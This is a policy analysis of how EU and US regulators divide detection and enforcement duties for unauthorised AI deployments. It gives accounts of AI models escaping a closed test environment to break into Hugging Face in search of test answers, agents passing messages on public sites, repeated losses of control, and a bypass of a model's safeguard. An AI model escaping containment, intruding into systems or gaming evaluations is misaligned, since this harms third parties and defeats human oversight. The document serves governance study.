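# Dividing detection and enforcement duties for unauthorised AI deployments among regulators

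## What counts as an unauthorised deployment, and which tasks have to be assigned

An unauthorised AI deployment is the release, supply, copying or running of an AI model without a permission required by the law, an official order or the model's owner. Examples include a company launching a product before sending a regulator the required paperwork, and a thief running a stolen model on rented computers abroad. Somebody has to notice the deployment, find out who is behind it, stop it and deal with the consequences. Governments seldom give all this work to one agency. In the European Union, national market surveillance authorities check most high-risk AI systems, much as they check other products. The European Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and go into many products. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls this a "complex allocation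 of authority". In the United States, a single incident may concern federal prosecutors, a state attorney general and an emergency-services office. Judging such a division requires knowing which events it must cover and what work each event creates.

### Deployment inside and outside the company

Statutes often define deployment more narrowly than everyday speech, in which deploying a model means putting it to use. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models (those whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations), defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving outsiders access mainly so that they can develop or evaluate the model does not count, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Colorado's law on high-risk AI systems defines "deploys" more broadly, as "to use", according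 to MultiState's *AI Policy Defined*. A company that runs a model only for its own staff could therefore be deploying it under Colorado's definition but not under California's.

Researchers call this in-house use internal deployment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines it as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it, and separates it from development, in which the tool is not yet doing operational work. Companies often run in-house versions with fewer safeguards and more access, including versions that comply with any request. An internal system may be able to change code or start training runs. Internal use also leaves almost none of the traces that an authority can follow after a public release, such as user complaints and press coverage. It can go on for a long time. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo,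 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public release.

Pistillo considers it an open question whether EU law covers internal deployment, while Kwon and Casper think it mostly does. The EU AI Act applies to systems that a provider puts into service, which includes supplying them for its "own use". The rules for general-purpose models mention only placing a model on the market, but a recital treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. This reading is plausible, but regulators should not plan around it until a court has agreed. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which defines "deploy" much as SB 53 does, deal with internal use separately. Both require large developers to send the state regular summaries of their internal-use risk assessments. Both also refer to models that a company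 uses "extensively" in-house, but neither defines how much use that is.

It is safer to divide duties using the broad meaning of "unauthorised deployment", which includes models that have not been launched as products. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI had not intended to release, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. Duties that began only at product launch would not have covered that model.

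### Whose permission is missing

Authorisation also takes several forms. An export licence is a full permission because an official can refuse it. A compulsory filing is weaker because the authority need not approve anything, but a launch without one still fails to meet a legal requirement. Private parties also grant permission. The owner of a model decides who may copy it, and the operator of a computer system decides who may enter it. They are usually different people, so a developer can authorise a test run that becomes unlawful when the model enters someone else's server without permission.

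Four cases follow from this, and they call for different watchers.

An *unfiled launch* is a release without a required notification, filing or approval. For example, a large developer might start operating a frontier model in New York without ever filing the disclosure statement that the RAISE Act requires. Kwon and Casper explain that the developer must file the statement with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates the model there, and must renew it every two years. The breach falls under regulation of products and their makers. It may have no victim and cause no damage, so nobody outside the company has much reason to complain.

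A *forbidden supply* means supplying a model to people or places that an order rules out. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes the US Commerce Department's order of June 2026 on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic would have made a forbidden supply if it had kept serving foreign customers without a licence after that order. Export-control law governs this case. The same model may be lawful to supply to one customer and unlawful to supply to another, and the evidence is in customer records.

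Another case is the *stolen copy*, in which an employee takes a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained model) and a stranger runs them on rented servers. Computer-crime law can cover the break-in, and trade-secret law can cover taking the secret and knowingly using it. Laws written for AI add little. SB 53 makes the theft of weights a reportable "critical safety incident" only if death or bodily injury results, and the New York statute has the same condition, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. If a foreign state stole a model, LawAI points out, the developer would often have no duty under SB 53 to report it.

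An *intruding agent* is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own and enters computers without their operator's permission. The standard example is the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in a closed environment with one link to the outside. The models found a flaw in that link, reached the internet and targeted Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold the test answers. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) stresses that nobody told the models to attack anyone.

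### Which of these is already an offence

Legislators wrote computer-crime law with human intruders in mind, so it is an awkward fit for an AI agent that breaks into a system. In the United States the main statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a law firm's client alert, argues that a company might be liable for recklessness if it switches off a model's safeguards and leaves it connected to outside networks. But the provision it relies on applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage as a result. Recklessness is therefore enough for the damage, but a prosecutor would still have to show that somebody intended the access.

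Cohen and colleagues also cite *United States v. Morris*, the 1991 decision in which an appeals court upheld a conviction over a self-replicating program that spread across university, government and military computers without further direction. That case is a closer parallel, but Morris wrote his program to spread to other machines, whereas OpenAI tried to contain its models. No court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion. An executive order of June 2026 directs the US attorney general to prioritise cases in which people use AI for illegal access. This changes the likelihood of prosecution but not the elements of the offence.

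Prosecution may be harder in Britain, because the basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a person to intend unauthorised access. The law firm Mishcon de Reya sees a potential gap where a company releases a dangerous system through negligence or recklessness.

American states have turned to general law. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 for unfair competition and public nuisance, as NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports. Alabama is investigating OpenAI under state consumer-protection laws, according to Reuters' *US state launches probe into OpenAI after AI agent hacks Hugging Face* (2026). Both states could act without a rule about deployment, but they will have to fit the facts into laws written for other purposes.

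No statute appears to use "unauthorised deployment" as a legal category. The nearest equivalent is in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025. It would prohibit developers from deploying an advanced system without complying with a federal evaluation programme. But it defines "deploy" as giving access outside the developer's custody, so the prohibition would not cover a model that stayed in-house. Elsewhere, the four cases fall under different bodies of law, each with its own enforcers, and an agency that is expert in one may have no authority in another.

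How a legislature words a prohibition determines how anyone could discover a breach. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) sort prohibitions by target in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. A ban on what a system *can do* requires testing before release, a ban on a particular *use* requires monitoring conduct, and a ban on a harmful *outcome* depends on incident reports and liability. In their sample, which excludes the United States and China, prohibitions address what an actor does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, and most breaches of rules on actors' conduct become visible only after someone has acted.

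### The chain of tasks

Every case involves the same six tasks. Each needs its own legal power, and an agency that does one well may be unable to do the next.

| Task | What the agency must establish or achieve | Power it needs | Type of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Something is running that may lack permission | Access to logs, filings, customer records and incident reports | Detection |
| Identify | Which model it is and who operates it | Compulsory questions to developers, cloud companies and others with records | Detection |
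| Decide | Whether a rule applies and someone broke it | Power to demand evidence and test the model | Enforcement |
| Stop | The model no longer runs, or no longer reaches the people or systems at risk | Emergency orders to the operator or the owner of the computers | Response |
| Penalise | The responsible party bears a cost | Fines, or authority to sue or prosecute | Enforcement |
| Repair | Victims recover and the fault does not recur | Orders to notify, correct and compensate | Enforcement |

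A *detection duty* is a legal obligation on a named body to look for breaches. A *response power* is legal authority to stop or restrict a deployment, if necessary by a temporary order. *Enforcement* means investigating a breach, ordering its correction and imposing penalties. These tasks overlap somewhat, since identifying an operator is often the first step of an investigation. Their order also varies. Deciding whether someone broke a rule can take months, but an uncontrolled agent can do its damage in a weekend, so an agency may have to use a temporary order to stop a deployment before anyone has established that it was unlawful.

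The Hugging Face case shows that detecting and stopping an attack can be separate from identifying the model behind it. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious agent activity on 27 June, but on-call staff concluded that they need not stop the evaluation. The models reached the open internet on 9 July and broke into Hugging Face two days later. OpenAI acknowledges that Hugging Face detected and contained the intruder. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, but when it went public on 16 July it still did not know which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI provided that information on 21 July. Hugging Face had excellent records but no means of making a developer answer questions.

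Public authorities acted later, and with weaker tools than the urgency of the case suggested. In August a coalition of states wrote to OpenAI demanding that it stop the kind of testing that had led to the hack. Such a letter is a request backed by the threat of a lawsuit, and California did not ask a court for an order until November. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation proven at trial, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The size of the penalty therefore depends almost entirely on how a court counts violations. Hugging Face could seek its own remedy, since the federal computer-crime statute lets a person who suffers loss from a violation sue.

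### Who is placed to notice first

The developer is usually best placed to detect an unauthorised deployment because it holds the logs, but it does not always check them. Reuters reports that OpenAI noticed the hacking spree only well after the threat had been contained and the FBI had been alerted. Anthropic found three intrusions by its own models when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review past test transcripts. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than the company had disclosed publicly or outsiders had discovered.

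Victims do not reliably detect intrusions. Hugging Face caught its intruder, but Cohen and colleagues note that two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not detected anything. Independent researchers later worked out part of what had happened. According to Fortune (2026), they traced OpenAI's agents to text-sharing sites, where the agents had exchanged more than 100 messages, and to a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University whose log exposed one user's access key. The researchers had no official role and could not compel anyone to confirm their findings.

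Companies that rent out computing power could be the first to see a stolen copy or a customer excluded by an order. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of large computer clusters to check their customers' identities and keep the ability to shut down resources used for training an advanced model, according to a California Assembly analysis. The governor vetoed it. An intelligence service may learn of a theft by a foreign state before the developer does, though it may be reluctant to reveal how it knows. Rivals watch each other's launches and might notice an unfiled one. A whistleblower is the most likely outside source for a model used only inside the company.

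AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, observe dangerous behaviour directly. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK's institute recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions by agents against real systems and people in ten of its own evaluation runs. They also found that almost every evaluation body in their sample lacks the power to act on what it finds.

### A power to look is not a duty to look

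A regulator can be well placed to notice a problem, or have the legal power to inspect for it, without being obliged to look. Under California's SB 53, for example, the Office of Emergency Services "shall review" incident reports from developers and "may review" those from the public. The office therefore has a legal duty to review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. Neither provision requires it to search for incidents that nobody reported, so these provisions do not create a detection duty.

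Powers that work "on request" are also limited because an agency must know whom to ask. The federal evaluation bill would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights from developers. But Kwon and Casper observe that a company could run a powerful internal system for years in breach of the bill without the department learning of it. New York's filing requirement helps by giving the state a list of developers, but the list does not show which models they run in-house.

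Companies as well as agencies can be assigned duties. SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, so a developer can avoid triggering the deadline by not looking for incidents. LawAI therefore recommends that California require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. It also recommends new state powers to compel records and testimony and to examine the systems involved.

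## Listing existing powers in the European Union

Under the EU AI Act, the responsible supervisor depends on whether the problem lies in a model or a system, and on who built each. A model is the underlying trained software, and a system is the product built around it, such as a chatbot or an agent that handles invoices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which officials call the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to give the Commission's AI Office a larger share of the supervision of systems. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the Commission could start enforcing the rules on general-purpose models.

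| What needs supervision | Supervisor | Provision in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | AI Office | Article 88 |
| Systems that a model's provider, or a company in the same group, builds on that model | AI Office | Article 75(1)(a) |
| Systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office | Article 75(1)(b) |
| Other AI systems | National market surveillance authorities | Article 74, and Article 79 for systems that present a risk |
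| Systems that EU institutions and agencies use | European Data Protection Supervisor | Article 74(9) |

A platform or search engine is "very large" if the Commission has designated it under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The rule for same-provider systems has four exceptions, which national authorities supervise: products under EU safety legislation, such as medical devices; critical infrastructure; certain systems that police, border authorities or financial institutions provide; and systems for the administration of justice. The AI Office has exclusive authority over a business that uses a system only if that business belongs to the provider's group. If a hospital misuses an agent that OpenAI built on its own model, the AI Office supervises OpenAI and a national authority supervises the hospital.

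National authorities have strong powers but, for now, few rules to enforce with them. *Regulating AI Agents* lists unannounced inspections, access to documentation and, under certain conditions, access to source code. Authorities can also ask online service providers to restrict the interfaces through which people reach a system, which works even when nobody has found the operator. The Omnibus postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, national authorities mainly enforce the Act's bans on certain practices and its transparency rules.

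### What "unauthorised" means without prior approval

Companies rarely need a regulator's permission to launch AI in the EU. Most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance, and general-purpose models need no approval. An unfiled launch in the EU is therefore one that lacks a required notice, document or representative.

A provider must notify the AI Office when it expects a model in training to cross the threshold for a model with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep certain documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Under Article 54, a provider outside the EU also needs an authorised representative, a person or company in the EU with a written mandate to act for it.

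None of these omissions takes a model off the market unless the Commission acts. Sometimes the Commission has to wait, because providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance, according to Sorbonne Université's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Supplying a model would be forbidden only after the Commission had restricted or withdrawn it.

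The Act barely addresses whether a model's owner has permitted its use. It defines a provider as someone who develops a model, or has one developed, and markets it under their own name. A thief who sells access to stolen weights does not clearly fit that definition. The law is clearer about models whose developers have kept them out of the EU. BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* explains that if the developer has clearly excluded the EU, whoever builds the model into a product for the EU market becomes the model's provider. The Commission can then pursue that provider.

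### From suspicion to withdrawal of a model

Article 89 covers monitoring, and the AI Office relies heavily on information from others to do it. Twenty-four providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed a voluntary code of practice under which they submit a safety report on each advanced model by the time of launch. Providers acting in good faith may submit the report up to 15 business days late, so a model can be in use for three weeks before the AI Office receives it. Companies that build on a model can complain about its provider. The AI Office has opened a channel for these complaints and another for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

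Under Article 90, a scientific panel of 60 independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a risk at EU level. The panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began in August, so it is hard to say how quickly it can produce an alert. An alert supports further investigation but does not oblige the AI Office to open one.

The usual next step is an information request under Article 91. According to Mondaq, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline. The AI Office chooses the deadline. More than two months after the first round of requests went out, it was still analysing the replies.

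The AI Act's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations* allows the AI Office to test a model itself after consulting the Board, which consists of representatives of the member states. The AI Office may evaluate a model for compliance only if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It may investigate systemic risk without requesting that information first, particularly after an alert from the panel. The Commission can appoint outside experts and request access through a programming interface or to the source code.

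Building the capacity to test advanced models would probably take the most time. In September 2026 the Commission was still building secure environments for these tests, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). *Regulating AI Agents* adds that the AI Office has no clear arrangement for obtaining the computing power they need.

Article 93 is the response power. The European Commission's *Article 93* lists what the Commission may request "where necessary and appropriate":

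- measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the EU representative;
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk at EU level;
- restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model.

Only the request to reduce a risk expressly depends on an evaluation. On this wording, the Commission could ask a provider to restrict a model in an emergency without testing it first. It would still have to show that the restriction was necessary and appropriate, which is difficult without evidence, and a cautious legal service would probably want the evaluation anyway. The AI Office may, but need not, begin with a "structured dialogue" with the provider. The list includes no separate temporary order, so the Commission would have to use a restriction instead.

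Article 101 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches such as having inadequate safeguards, ignoring an information request or obstructing an evaluation. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

The AI Office has stronger powers over AI systems than over the models inside them. For systems under its authority, Articles 75a to 75c allow it to inspect business premises, seal records, order a company to preserve data and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. It can inspect only premises in the Union, however, and the leading American developers keep much of their work elsewhere. If a company obstructs an inspection, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. The AI Office must notify the national authority concerned before it bans or restricts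 a system in that country, and must give the company its preliminary findings before it formally finds a breach. The detailed rules for these proceedings were still a draft on 19 November, when the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) asked for better protection of third parties who give the Commission information.

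### Who receives incident reports

Providers of high-risk systems normally report serious incidents to national authorities under Article 73. If the AI Office supervises the system, providers report to the Office, which must promptly pass the relevant information to the authority in the country where the provider or its representative is based. Providers of models with systemic risk report to the AI Office under Article 55. The rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so only the duty to report on models matters for now.

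Under the AI Act, an incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly led to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). An agent that enters a company's computers, copies some credentials and leaves may not meet any of these conditions. Even if it does, somebody has to trace the harm to a particular model. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that this can be difficult when the model, the tools and the setting come from different companies.

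Regulators' duties after receiving a report also differ. The Act explicitly requires the competent authority to respond to a serious incident involving a high-risk system, but lets the Commission decide whether to respond to one involving a model. The AI Office could therefore take no action on an alarming report about a frontier model without missing any deadline.

### The first use of the powers

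Mondaq dates the first formal information requests to 29 August 2026, less than four weeks after the powers began. One set covered the security of models, testing by outside experts and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks with the AI Office. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) counts "more than thirty" recipients for both sets together, so it is unclear how many companies received the first set. The Commission did not name the companies at first, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* identifies OpenAI and Anthropic.

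On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, this time about specific incidents: how many there had been, which models were involved and which had occurred in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told four journalists in Lisbon that the Commission was asking because it lacked an overall picture. The companies had reported incidents, she said, but they do not always know what their own agents are doing, and the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

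The Commission acted quickly for a new regulator, and its powers did get answers. Its detection of incidents was much less impressive. Although it has a legal right to incident reports from the developers it worries about most, it still had to write to them in November to find out how many incidents there had been.

### Staff and missing authorities

The AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, against a target of 140, according to *Regulating AI Agents*. They were spread over six units, some of which promote AI rather than police it. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code of practice wanted 200 people working on the AI Act, including 100 in the safety unit. Pay is an obstacle to hiring, as senior technical staff earn a base salary of $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute. The Omnibus now requires that the AI Office receive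 "adequate resources", but gives no number and leaves the budget procedure unchanged.

Member states had to designate their national authorities by 2 August 2025. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the Commission's list named a single point of contact in only eight of the 27 countries. The count was still eight in April, when the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* marked three of them (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) as awaiting final adoption. Germany and France had no entry. A country without an entry may still have an authority doing the work, since the list covers contact points and may lag behind national law. But an authority elsewhere that wanted to hand over a case to that country could not have used the list to find out whom to call. When enforcement began in August, the Commission was still reminding governments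 to designate their authorities properly and fund them.

### An agent built on another company's model

Suppose a Spanish company builds a purchasing agent on Anthropic's model and sells it to a retailer in Austria. The agent guesses a supplier's password and gets into the supplier's computers. The AI Office supervises Anthropic as the model's provider, while national authorities supervise the Spanish company and the Austrian retailer. If the supplier wants somebody prosecuted, it must go to the police, because the AI Act does not replace criminal law.

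The cause may be that the model too readily works around obstacles, that the Spanish company gave the agent too many tools, or that the retailer switched off a safeguard. The national authorities can inspect the product and its use, but only the AI Office has enforcement powers over the model. Each regulator could reasonably conclude that the main fault lay with a company another regulator supervises. The national authorities may also have no breach to pursue, because a purchasing agent is probably not a high-risk system and the rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

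If Anthropic had built the same agent itself, the AI Office would supervise both the model and the product. Who supervises an agent therefore depends on which company owns it rather than on how dangerous it is. A model developer could remove an unchanged agent from national supervision by buying the company that makes it.

### A model used only in-house

When a developer uses a model only internally, the AI Office is the likely supervisor, because it oversees companies that run their own systems on their own models. But it is unclear whether the Act applies at all. Pistillo explains that the rule on systems for a provider's own use covers only use "in the Union", so it is debatable whether the rule covers a system that staff use only in San Francisco. Another provision covers systems outside the EU if their output is used in the Union.

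The European Commission interprets the rules on models fairly broadly. According to its *General FAQ*, its guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. An internal model that writes most of the code for a commercial chatbot might well qualify. But the guidelines are not legally binding, and a company with hundreds of millions of euros at stake would have good reason to challenge them.

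Two exemptions cover research. Article 2(6) exempts models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, considers this exemption narrow because research must be the only purpose. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or enters service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

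If a provider is going to release a model, its duties to manage systemic risk cover the model's whole life, including development. This puts the regulator in a stronger position than it has with a powerful model that the company never intends to release.

### What the AI Office could have done about Hugging Face

The July intrusion took place before the Commission's enforcement powers began. The Commission could ask questions but could not yet fine a company for refusing to answer. In practice, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI had volunteered access to one of its cyber models, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no access to its Mythos model. The British institute had already tested Mythos.

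Having these powers earlier would probably not have stopped the attack. The early warning stayed inside OpenAI, and nothing in Articles 89 to 93 would have brought it to a regulator's attention. Once the models reached the internet, they took only two days to enter Hugging Face, which is too fast for any procedure that starts with a letter and a deadline. According to ECO, two models generated more than 700 agents, which carried out the attack together.

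The AI Office might have helped identify the source during the five days between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's. Only a few companies could have built such a model, so a regulator with binding powers could have written to all of them on the first day. It would have needed staff on duty to send the letters, and it would have had to demand replies within about 48 hours.

Since 2 August the AI Office has been able to demand OpenAI's records, evaluate its models and request restrictions. These powers are harder to use here because the main model involved was internal. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies cannot assume the Act exempts such models. OpenAI could reply that it was testing, which Article 2(8) excludes. The Commission could answer that a test which breaks into another company's servers has become a test in real-world conditions,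 which the exclusion does not cover. This argument is reasonable, but OpenAI had tried to keep the test in a closed environment, and a court might hesitate to treat an escape as testing. It is also uncertain whether the Commission could fine a company for what happened in July, before it had the power to impose fines.

Nobody has had to settle this so far. Virkkunen confirmed that the companies had reported their incidents to the AI Office, which suggests that they would rather cooperate than dispute the scope of the Act. A regulator can rely on that cooperation for some time, but should not treat it as legal authority. Based on the public dates, the specific questions about incidents went out 118 days after the intrusion.

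### Brussels or the national capitals

The case for central supervision is strongest for the models themselves. A handful of companies, most of them outside the EU, supply the same models to every member state. If 27 national authorities each investigated these models, they would repeat the same tests and compete for the same few specialists. The EU enlarged the AI Office's role for the sake of coherence, given the reach of these models and the systems built on them. Marcelin also reports researchers' concern that national enforcement will be uneven. A single office that reads incident reports from every country may also notice patterns that one country's reports would not show. *Regulating AI Agents* recommends that the AI Office or another central body pool the information that authorities already collect under the Act.

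National authorities are closer to the people who use AI and the people it harms. They take complaints in the local language, and they include or work with regulators who understand banks and medical devices, which is why the EU did not give the AI Office those areas. The Commission also depends on national authorities more than the legal texts suggest, because it cannot force its way into a building and needs national officials when a company resists. Market surveillance authorities are supposed to be independent and impartial, whereas the AI Office is legally part of the Commission, which promotes the use of AI in Europe as well as enforcing the rules. A complainant may therefore prefer to go to a national authority.

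The argument for centralising enforcement seems right for frontier models, mainly because most countries could not hire the people to do the work. It is weaker for agents and other products, where the first signs of trouble are likely to appear locally. A national authority that suspects a breach in a system under the AI Office's exclusive authority can only refer the case to the AI Office. It must name the company, describe the facts and identify the rules the company may have broken. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act. That may be reasonable for a labelling dispute, but the Hugging Face intrusion began and ended within days, and the Omnibus sets no shorter limit for urgent cases.

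## Listing existing powers in the United States

No federal statute requires an AI developer to seek approval for a new model or notify the government of it. Federal agencies rely instead on executive orders, agreements with companies and laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. California and New York have passed reporting rules. The federal bodies that test advanced models have no power to restrict them. Only one federal body has restricted a model, and it leaves testing to others.

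| Federal body | What it can see | What it can order |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Models that developers choose to submit | Nothing, though it decides which models qualify for review |
| Treasury Department | Software flaws that companies report to a voluntary clearinghouse | Nothing under the June 2026 order; nobody has tried its sanctions powers on a model |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | The same reports, and the state of federal networks | Security measures at civilian federal agencies, but not at developers |
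| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Models that developers share by agreement | Nothing |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | Licence applications, and what others in government pass on | An export licence requirement, with immediate effect |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Company records, once it opens an investigation | An end to unfair or deceptive practices |
| Justice Department | Evidence from criminal investigations | Nothing directly, but it can prosecute |

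### A voluntary review before release

Most of the federal arrangements for seeing a model early come from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three departments 60 days to design a review of the most capable models. These were the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) acting through the NSA, and Homeland Security acting through CISA. The NSA's director uses classified tests to decide how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may then ask whether a model it is building qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will receive the model early.

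The 30 days come before the release to those partners, not before the public launch, although press accounts often confuse the two. The tests also cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that was very good at designing pathogens but unremarkable at hacking would fall outside the order's definition.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if 30 days are too few. It also notes that the order provides no new money. The Treasury, for example, has to run the clearinghouse for software flaws but had not specifically requested funds for it. In this report's terms, none of these agencies has a detection duty, because they must build a way to examine the models that developers bring to them but nobody is required to look for other models.

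Section 3(c) of the order rules out reading the review as a licensing scheme, but this limit applies only to that section. Another clause preserves every department's existing legal authority, so the Commerce Department kept its power to require export licences. It used that power ten days later.

### The testers and the licensers at Commerce

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluates frontier models under agreements with their developers. Earlier agreements gave NIST access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. But the Congressional Research Service notes that those agreements left out other frontier companies and did not provide for informing the public of the results. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, describes CAISI as underfunded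 and without a confirmed director.

BIS administers export controls. Normally it publishes a list of controlled goods and technologies, and a company that wants to send one abroad applies for a licence, which the State, Defense and Energy departments also review. BIS can act much faster by sending an "is informed" letter, in which it privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement applies at once, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The letters often precede a public rule.

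### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from launch to restoration

Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that in the weeks before the release, the company worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers to attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the launch (Freifeld and Shepardson, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

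Researchers at Amazon then found a way round one of Fable's safeguards. As Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Amazon builds rival models but is also a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. It therefore had reasons to want Fable both to succeed and to fail. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, writes that the finding reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

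At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it, with immediate effect, to have a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, in any country. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, but not permanent residents. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening, including Americans.

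Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on the Monday. By then, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for an approved list of organisations, in a second letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The exemption also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, who had been locked out of their employer's best model for two weeks. Rozenshtein had warned that shutting them out could remove some of the people needed to fix the problem.

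Fable 5 stayed unavailable a little longer. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and both models returned on 1 July, nineteen days after the shutdown. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases and inform it of malicious activity.

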